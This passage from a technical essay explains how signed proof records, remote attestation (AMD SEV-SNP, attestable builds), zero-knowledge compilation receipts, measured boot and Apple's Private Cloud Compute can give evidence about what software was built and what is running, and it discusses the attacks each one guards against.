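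*StatClaim* (2026) issues Lean certificates for statistical claims. The certificates contain digests of the sources but no signature, so they don't establish who issued them. RuVector, a Rust package, defines a signed proof record, but the record uses its own 82-byte format. Two SHA-256 digests would take up 64 of those bytes, leaving 18 for everything else.

*About Trust and Proof* (Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller, 2024) describes DAMF, the research system closest to a signed proof record. DAMF was designed to let one proof system reuse another's theorems. Each record contains a signer, a theorem and, usually, the tool and version that proved it. However, the records are about theorems in general and have no field for a shipped file.

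### A worked record

Suppose a university group has rechecked one of the no-crash theorems that Anthropic announced in October 2026. The theorem is about a RISC-V program that tests an XML parser. An in-toto record of the result might look like this. The type, names, version and digests are invented, and a real record would also give the version of the in-toto format.

```json
{
  "subject": [{ "name": "xml_test",
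                "digest": { "sha256": "4b1f..." } }],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:formal-proof:v1",
  "predicate": {
    "statement": { "name": "no_crash", "sha256": "c07e..." },
    "axioms": ["functional_extensionality_dep"],
    "checker": { "name": "Rocq", "version": "9.1.0",
                 "sha256": "71aa..." },
    "instructionSetModel": { "name": "riscv-model",
                             "sha256": "e2d9..." },
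    "environment": ["input under 64 MB", "one thread",
                    "no dynamic linking", "Linux model e85c..."],
    "proof": { "uri": "<download address>", "sha256": "08b3..." }
  }
}
```

If the record didn't include the binary's digest, an attacker could attach the record to any file. Imamura (2026) calls this a mix-and-match attack in *Attestable Audit*. The digest prevents it only if the group generated the bytes in the theorem from the file that the digest identifies, not from the author's list.

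The digest of the statement prevents an author from proving something weaker and calling the program "formally verified". It has to cover the definitions as well as the last line. Al Wardani and colleagues use this Rocq example:

```
Definition lincomb (n j k : nat) :=
  exists x y, n = x * j + y * k.
Theorem ex_coq : forall n : nat, 8 <= n -> lincomb n 3 5.
```

The theorem is that every whole number from 8 upwards is a sum of threes and fives. If an attacker redefines `lincomb` to be true of all numbers, the line stating the theorem stays the same but its proof becomes trivial. DAMF therefore stores the formula together with its definitions and the language version. Two honest checkers also have to compute the digest in the same way, because an extra space in the source would otherwise change it. The digest only helps a user who knows which value to expect, so someone they trust must have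 read the statement that the digest identifies.

Even a well-chosen statement may give no assurance if its proof relies on a false axiom. An author could add the axiom that every program exits normally on every input, then prove `no_crash` in one line. The statement and its digest would not change. The only axiom listed in the example, that two functions are equal if they give equal results on all inputs, is common in Rocq. A user's tool can check the listed axioms against a short list of permitted ones.

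If the record doesn't identify the checker, an author can use an old version with a known bug, like the one in Lean's kernel behind the Collatz "disproof". Nobody can tell afterwards which records the bug affects. The digest of the checker's file also guards against an altered copy with the right version number. A tool that reads such records should reject versions it doesn't recognise. *AlchemQ* (2026), which issues certificates for optimised quantum circuits, does roughly this, returning "inconclusive" for an unknown format version.

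An attacker who can choose the instruction-set model could use one in which writes outside the program's memory have no effect. Every buffer overflow would then be harmless in the model but not on a real chip. The statement's digest already covers the model if it covers all the definitions. A separate field for the model is still useful because it lets users check whether others use the same model and find the affected records if the model turns out to be wrong.

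The environment field summarizes the theorem's conditions, such as the 64 MB limit on input files, because few users will read the theorem itself. If users don't know about the limit, an attacker can send them a 65 MB file, which the proof doesn't cover. Dynamic linking also matters, because someone could replace a shared library without changing the binary's digest. If the field and the theorem disagree, the theorem takes precedence.

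Without the proof's address and digest, nobody else can recheck the proof, so a group that signs false records runs little risk of being caught. The digest stops the download site from substituting another proof. Rechecking also requires the checker, libraries and scripts to stay available. StatClaim's replay, for example, needs the same versions of its sources and dependencies.

Announcements already give readers much of this information, but in prose, which a package manager can't use to decide whether to install a file. For example, the Ethereum Foundation has reported on Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence of program runs. The report lists the RISC-V model, the extraction tools, the theorem statements and the axioms among the things readers must trust.

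Even a complete record would leave one gap. Imamura points out that a developer can run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. A failed attempt doesn't make a later proof less valid, but an author who couldn't prove that a program returns the right answer may publish only the proof that it doesn't crash. Users should therefore decide which theorem they need before they look at which proofs have been published.

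### One signer, several signers, or rechecking

If the only signer is dishonest or careless, or somebody takes over its account, the user accepts a false record. SLSA's verification summaries rely on a single signer, a verifier that checks the evidence and signs the result. SLSA allows users who trust the verifier to accept the result without seeing the evidence.

Requiring several signers helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three groups wrongly approves one false proof in 100. The chance that at least two of them approve the same one is

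3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single group. But if all three run the same version of Rocq, and a bug in it accepts one false proof in 1,000, that shared 0.1% is already the larger risk, and a fourth group with the same checker wouldn't reduce it. So the user's rule should require different checkers as well as different signers, which is easier for Lean, with its many independent checkers, than for Rocq.

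GitHub's tool passes a file if at least one record is valid, so a user who wants valid records from two signers has to run it once for each signer or write a script. The user also has to check whether any signers are the same people or copy each other's results.

A user who rechecks the proof doesn't have to trust any signer, but still has to trust the theorem's definitions and the checker. A determined user could recheck the proof for one fuzz-test binary, but some proofs are too large for that. Al Wardani and colleagues mention a proof about a mathematical problem called Schur Number Five that takes up two petabytes. For a program that controls money or medical equipment, a good compromise is to require two signers who use different checkers, and to recheck the proof oneself before the first installation.

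### Withdrawing a record

When somebody finds a bug in a checker, the signatures on old records remain valid, and the records can't be deleted from the log. Adding a record that contradicts the old one doesn't help either. GitHub made its verification "monotonic" in 2025, so once a file passes, no further record can make it fail. This stops a malformed record from blocking a legitimate program, but a signed withdrawal also has no effect unless the user's tool checks for it separately.

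In DAMF, users decide what to trust by keeping lists of trusted and distrusted signers and tools. If a tool version turns out to be unsound, every record that depends on it becomes unusable. For Lean's kernel bug, users would reject records made with versions before the July 2026 fix. The signers could then run the same proofs through the corrected checker and issue new records. Most proofs that weren't written to exploit the bug should pass unchanged.

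A faulty instruction-set model takes more work to repair because the theorem itself has to change and somebody has to adapt the proof, as happened with xv6. Until somebody makes such a repair, the program has no valid record, even though its bytes may be fine.

Users also need to learn when a record is withdrawn, and an attacker who controls the connection could block that news. One remedy is for signers to publish a dated list of valid records every week, and for the user's tool to reject any list more than, say, ten days old. The attacker can then prevent an installation but can't make the tool accept a withdrawn record for long. However, the signers have to keep publishing, and if a volunteer group loses interest and stops, its users will have no valid records.

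### Stolen keys and accounts

Someone who steals a long-lived signing key can sign false records that users will trust until they learn of the theft. The owner then has to withdraw the key, which normally invalidates the genuine records too. If a log shows when it received each record, users can keep the records it received before the theft and reject the rest. They have to rely on the log's date because the thief can put any date in the record itself.

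Sigstore's signing keys are useless after a few minutes, so an attacker would more likely target the account or workflow that can request new certificates. Someone who takes over the group's GitHub account can sign records in its name, and those records will pass every check in the verification command. The group can discover this by watching the log for unexpected entries, then recover the account and publish the digests of the false records. Requiring a second signer protects users in the meantime, provided that the same administrator doesn't control both accounts.

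## Can hardware or cryptography vouch for what was built and what is running?

The signature on a record identifies an account, not the machine that did the work. Some processors have their own signing key, which ordinary software can't read. In remote attestation, the processor uses this key to sign a statement about the software it has loaded, and a distant user can check that statement. This can provide evidence about how a file was built. It can also provide evidence about whether a server is running that file, which neither a digest nor a proof can establish.

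### From loaded code to a signed quote

On an ordinary cloud server, the provider's hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer, can read and change everything inside them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes hardware meant to prevent this. SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. The processor also keeps a table that records the owner of each page of physical memory. Without the table, the hypervisor couldn't read the encrypted pages, but it could swap two of them or put back an old copy.

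Suppose a client wants to send data to such a virtual machine only if it is running a particular program:

1. The hypervisor loads the virtual machine's initial contents, including the kernel and the program. The Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, computes a digest of them, called the measurement.
2. The virtual machine starts, and the client sends it a new random number.
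3. The program creates a key pair. It asks the Secure Processor for a quote, a signed statement, and supplies a digest of the random number and the public key to go in it.
4. The Secure Processor adds the measurement, the virtual machine's configuration and the firmware versions. It signs the quote with a key derived from a secret that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture.
5. The client checks the signature against AMD's certificates, checks the digest from step 3, and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If everything matches, it encrypts its data with the public key.

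The random number stops a dishonest provider from reusing an old quote. The public key stops the provider from relaying a genuine quote from one machine while a different machine receives the data, because only the measured program has the private key.

The client still has to know which measurement to expect. It can compute the measurement from a copy of the image (the file with the initial contents) or rely on someone who has already done so. Asad and colleagues call the measurement "identity, not behavior", because an image with a back door still gets a valid quote.

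### Whom the client has to trust

A client that accepts a quote needs to trust AMD, but doesn't need to trust the hypervisor, the provider's administrators or the other customers on the server. It relies on the chip having no back door, the Secure Processor's firmware having no serious bug, and AMD protecting its root keys and issuing certificates only for real chips.

Asad and colleagues, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, add that the client must trust whoever houses the server not to physically attack the running hardware. This is usually the same company that the client distrusts as the hypervisor's operator.

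Researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of protection with equipment attached to a server's memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a response to one such attack, repeats that the company considers these physical attacks out of scope, and SecurityWeek reports that AMD takes the same position. That position is reasonable for a customer worried about remote hackers, but it doesn't help a user who suspects the server's owner. An attack may also affect more than one server, since someone who extracts a signing key can sign quotes for software that never ran in a protected environment.

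AMD tries to limit the damage from firmware bugs by giving each firmware version its own signing key. In simplified form, the chip contains a root secret r, and firmware with security version v, from 0 to 255, gets a value kᵥ from which it derives its key:

kᵥ = the result of applying a hash function H to r, 255 − v times in a row.

Firmware at version 7 can apply H once more to get the value for version 6, but it can't reverse H to get the value for version 8. So an attacker who breaks into version 7 can't sign as version 8, and clients can refuse quotes from version 7. This protection fails if an attacker obtains r. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained it on first-generation SEV-SNP chips using only software, which let them forge quotes for any firmware version.

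The manufacturer could also cheat. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestation quotes for a fake machine.

Side channels are another weakness. A virtual machine shares caches and other parts of the processor with the hypervisor, which may be able to infer secrets from timing. Such a leak matters less to a user who only wants to know that the right program ran, unless the secret is the signing key.

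### Builds that come with a quote

Hugenroth and colleagues use a protected environment to tie a file to its source without anybody having to repeat the build. The main difficulty is that a build runs scripts from the repository, and a hostile script could alter the build machine's record of which source it used. Their design therefore puts the build in a sandbox inside the protected environment, with a small program called the Enclave Client outside the sandbox:

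1. A new protected environment starts from a public image with a known measurement, and the Enclave Client opens the sandbox.
2. The sandbox downloads the source and build instructions and reports their digest. The Enclave Client accepts one such digest, before the build starts, and no later changes.
3. The build runs and reports the digest of the finished file.
4. The Enclave Client requests a quote that covers the image, the source digest and the file's digest.
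5. The system publishes the quote in a transparency log and destroys the environment.

If a hostile script reports a false digest in step 3, the user's file won't match the quote. The script could instead deliver a malicious file with the right digest, but a reader can find the script in the recorded source.

Hugenroth and colleagues consider attackers who control the network, work for the cloud provider or have physical access to the machines. They assume the protected hardware withstands all these attackers, which is more than Intel and AMD promise. They don't try to keep the source secret or the service available, and their design can't detect a back door in the source.

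The protocol was also modelled in Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols. For each of four kinds of attack, Tamarin found a successful attack if the user skipped the relevant check, and none if the user performed the check. This is good evidence that the message exchange is sound, but the model assumes that the hardware is secure.

The prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which put some of the trusted hardware on separate cards outside the main processor. Hugenroth and colleagues used the prototype to build 11 projects. Five were Debian packages that were still unreproducible, including the text editor NeoVim. The others were the Linux kernel, clang, tcc, the cryptographic library libsodium, xz and their own checking tool. None of the projects needed source code changes, and the changes to a project's workflow file typically came to fewer than ten lines.

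| | Ordinary server | Protected environment | Protected environment, hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 projects | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |
| clang, build step | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| NeoVim, build step | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

Overall, builds took 14% longer with the standard sandbox and 62% longer with the hardened one. Starting the environment added about 42 seconds per build, which a service could hide by keeping some environments ready. NeoVim's build got faster with the standard sandbox, probably because the protected environment keeps all its files in memory.

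An attestable build doesn't have to be reproducible, so it also works for phone firmware with a signature embedded in it. It works for closed-source software too. With attestable builds, SolarWinds' customers could have checked that an update came from a source revision that an independent auditor had read, even though they couldn't read the source themselves.

Hugenroth and colleagues think their system would also have forced the xz attacker to put the malicious build file in the public repository. It would have done so only if distributions had refused release archives without a quote, and somebody would still have had to notice the file.

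If a build is also reproducible, three protected environments can each run it on a different manufacturer's hardware. If all three produce the same file, the user is safe as long as at least one manufacturer is honest, and doesn't need to know which.

The quote doesn't show that everything used in the build was harmless. If the public image contains a tampered compiler, the finished file still gets a valid quote, so Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first image reproducible and bootstrapping it from as little code as possible. The source digest covers only the repository. Some of the projects they tested download dependencies during the build, so a user has to check that the repository pins those dependencies by digest.

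The same method could make a record of a proof check more reliable. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest attesting other results, such as vulnerability scans, and a proof checker could run in the sandbox just as a compiler does. The quote would then cover the checker, the theorem, the proof and the result. Someone who took over a university group's account couldn't fake such a quote, though the hardware's manufacturer could.

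### A cryptographic receipt for one compilation

Ron and Monperrus avoid trusting a chip manufacturer by running the compiler in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that executes RISC-V instructions and outputs a cryptographic proof that it executed them correctly. Unlike a proof in Rocq or Lean, this proof is evidence that one particular computation gave one result, with a negligible chance of error if the cryptography is sound.

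The virtual machine records every step of the run and turns it into equations. If an instruction adds two 32-bit numbers a and b and gets c, for example, the equations could be

a + b = c + 2³² × k and k × (k − 1) = 0.

The second equation forces k to be 0 or 1, so c is the sum with any carry dropped. Other equations keep a, b and c within 32 bits. A compilation produces a huge number of these equations. The virtual machine combines them into polynomials, which the user's software tests at random points. This works because two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points. If d is 2³⁰, say, and there are 2¹²⁰ points to choose from, a false equation passes one test with a probability of at most 2⁻⁹⁰.

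Ron and Monperrus ran ChibiCC, a teaching compiler with about 10,000 lines of C, in a virtual machine called RISC Zero. Each run produces a "receipt" containing the proof, the generated assembly, and a digest of the source. To check the receipt, the user also needs the digest of the compiler's binary.

Ron and Monperrus tested 200 C files generated by Csmith and 52 that they picked by hand from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium, avoiding files that ChibiCC couldn't handle. All 252 files got valid receipts. The table gives medians.

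| | Csmith | OpenSSL | libsodium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 200 | 31 | 21 |
| Ordinary compilation | 0.009 s | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Compilation with proof | 79 s | 81 s | 82 s |
| Checking the receipt | 50 s | 49 s | 49 s |
| Size of the receipt | 2.8 MB | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB |

In further tests on the library files, they changed the compiler, the source or the output, or paired a receipt with the wrong source file. The check failed every time, as it should have. These were simple substitutions, though, and did not test the proof system itself.

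These proofs are neither short nor quick to check, though proofs of this kind are usually described as both. The largest receipt was 114 MB, for an 83 KB source file. Ron and Monperrus argue that one proof, though it takes a lot of computation to produce, can serve many checks that each take little. But a user with the source and the compiler could recompile a typical OpenSSL file more than 20,000 times in the time it takes to check its receipt once.

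The time needed to check a receipt hardly grows with the size of the source, so receipts could eventually save work on long compilations. But proving made compilation roughly 10,000 times slower, and at that rate the 54-minute clang build would take about a year.

For now, a receipt is mainly useful to someone who can't recompile the program. For example, a vendor could show its source to an auditor and give customers only the receipt. The customers would still need evidence about the assembler and the linker, because ChibiCC outputs assembly, not a finished binary.

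### Running a verified compiler this way

Both methods provide evidence that a particular compiler turned a particular source into a particular output. In the earlier notation, this is C(S) = F, or C(S) = A if the output is assembly. Neither method establishes that the output is a correct translation, so a program broken by a compiler bug still gets a valid quote or receipt.

The same is true of a compiler with Thompson's back door. Ron and Monperrus allow the person who makes the receipt to supply the compiler as a ready-made binary. As they say, this avoids an infinite regress, but only because the user accepts that binary without knowing where it came from.

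If the compiler were verified, a user with a proof about the source could rely on the receipt instead of running the compiler again. Ron and Monperrus suggest a similar design, in which the compiler outputs a safety proof for its result and the virtual machine proves that the compiler ran.

CompCert's theorem would extend the result to assembly. But CompCert's binary comes from the unproved OCaml compiler, so the digest in the check would identify a file that the theorem doesn't cover. CakeML fits better because its developers have a theorem about the compiler's own bytes, and it outputs machine code. Somebody would need to produce a version for the 32-bit RISC-V instructions that the prototype executes, though. CakeML takes two or three seconds to compile "hello world" on an Intel processor and would take six to eight hours with a 10,000-fold slowdown.

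A protected environment could run the same compiler at close to normal speed. This is the more practical choice for anyone willing to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The zero-knowledge version requires trust in the cryptography and in the virtual machine's equations. If one equation is missing, someone might be able to "prove" a run that never happened. The Lean proofs about SP1, a similar system, are meant to rule out such errors.

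### Measured boot

Most computers load their software in stages, so one measurement at the beginning isn't enough. In measured boot, each stage computes the digest d of the next stage before starting it, and adds d to a protected register m:

new m = H(old m followed by d).

Suppose m starts at 0, the boot loader's digest is d₁ and the kernel's is d₂. The firmware changes m to H(0, d₁) and starts the boot loader, which changes m to H(H(0, d₁), d₂) and starts the kernel. Software can add digests to m in this way but can't set it to a chosen value. The boot loader records the kernel's digest before the kernel runs, so a tampered kernel can't erase its own digest. A tampered boot loader could record a false digest for the kernel, but the firmware has already recorded the boot loader's own digest.

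No earlier stage can measure the first one, so users have to trust it. It is usually code the manufacturer built into the chip.

The theorem for CakeML's Silver processor assumed that the right program was in memory. A quote that includes m would be evidence for that assumption, but it would not prevent the wrong software from starting. Secure boot is meant to do that by having each stage check that the next one has a valid signature before starting it.

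Anyone checking their own laptop this way should verify the quote on a second device, since a compromised laptop could display any result.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A cloud service can publish measurements of its software so that users' devices can refuse any server that doesn't match them. The best-known example handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original 2024 design, which used servers with Apple's own chips.

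Apple records the measurements of each software release in a public transparency log. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the servers' certificates and measurements, then encrypts the request so that only servers running a release from the log can read it. Those servers can run only code that Apple has signed and measured, and they have no remote shell for administrators.

Apple promised to publish every production image within 90 days of logging it, or when relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. Phones may therefore send data to a new release before outsiders have inspected it, though Apple can't remove the release from the log without detection. Researchers mostly have to study the binaries, because Apple publishes only part of the source code.

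The design also limits what an attacker could gain by breaking into one server. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the phone encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. The attacker could read a small share of the requests but couldn't easily select a particular person's.

In 2024, Apple made the chips, issued the certificates, wrote the software, ran the servers and supplied the phone software that checks those servers. Attestation in a system like this can protect users from a rogue employee or a hacked administrator account. It offers much less protection from Apple itself, although to deceive users Apple would have to leave evidence in the log or forge its own hardware's quotes. Outsiders examine parts of the process that a phone can't check. For example, Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers an Ernst & Young audit of the controls over setting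 up these servers, for the year to April 2026.

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that some requests would run on Google's servers, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, these servers use protected environments on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors, along with a Google security chip. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker who can forge only one manufacturer's attestation quotes would still fail.

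This arrangement involves more companies, but it also means Apple no longer makes all the hardware that checks its software. Apple keeps control of the software and has promised to publish all the binaries. It said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

Google has a similar service for its Pixel phones, which also uses remote attestation, according to MacRumors' *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025).

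Software in the log can still have bugs. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* described a serious flaw in the service's start-up software, for which Apple paid a $150,000 reward. A server with this flaw could have had exactly the measurements that phones expected. Publishing the software did help, because the researcher found the flaw in the copy of the system that Apple provides for research.

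### What can change after loading

A measurement describes the software at the moment it was loaded. If an attacker later uses a buffer overflow to take over the program, the measurement stays the same, and the machine can still produce valid quotes. For example, an attacker could have used a malicious ZIP file to exploit the overflow in Lean's runtime and take over a server that ran lean-zip with the expected digest.

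A proof can close much of this gap. If a theorem about the binary rules out memory errors on every input, an attacker can't use one to take over the program. The measurement then remains good evidence of what the program does an hour later, provided the rest of the measured software is also sound.

The measurement also doesn't cover settings and data that arrive after it is taken. Suppose a measured program reads the address of its backup server from a file on an unmeasured disk. Whoever controls the disk can redirect the backups without changing the quote. To prevent this, the image has to include such settings, or the program has to check their digest before using them.

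Monitoring a program while it runs gives a different kind of evidence. *From Specs to Apps* (Said, Morio and colleagues, 2026) compares recorded network messages and cryptographic operations from Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web with formal models of the protocol. The observed runs fitted the models. Monitoring can catch bugs that a load-time measurement misses, but Said and colleagues trust the code that records the events and exclude malicious apps, which could leak messages in ways the monitor doesn't record.

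### Checking a theorem's assumptions with a quote

Proofs about machine code rely on many assumptions about the machine. Zellic's theorem about an x86 Linux program, for example, assumes a particular processor model and a particular vDSO, the small library that Linux adds to each process. If that program ran in a protected virtual machine, an attestation quote could help confirm several of these assumptions.

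| Assumption | Evidence from the quote | What the user still has to trust or check |
|---|---|---|
| The program's exact bytes are in memory | The measurement, if the initial image contains the program | That the kernel loads the program correctly |
| The vDSO is the expected one | The measurement of the kernel, which supplies the vDSO | That the kernel behaves like the Linux model in the proof |
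| The processor is the expected model | A certificate for the individual chip, and the firmware and microcode versions | That the chip behaves like the processor model in the proof |
| Nothing outside the process interferes | The configuration of the protected environment | Other programs in the same virtual machine, and physical attacks |
| The kernel never refuses a request for memory | None, because this depends on later events | That the virtual machine has enough memory throughout the run |

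The last assumption is particularly hard to guarantee, because SEV-SNP leaves the hypervisor in charge of physical memory and scheduling. The hypervisor can withhold resources from the virtual machine or stop it at any time. It also controls the disks and other devices. A theorem that assumes the disk works correctly, such as the one about xv6, would need a model that assumes less about the disk before it applied to a virtual machine with an untrusted host.

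A client can check the theorem's assumptions automatically only if they are in a form that software can compare with an attestation quote. The record of a checked proof could list the acceptable measurements and firmware versions in its environment field. A client could then refuse to send data to a machine with a different kernel, or with microcode that has a known fault, even if the program had the right digest.
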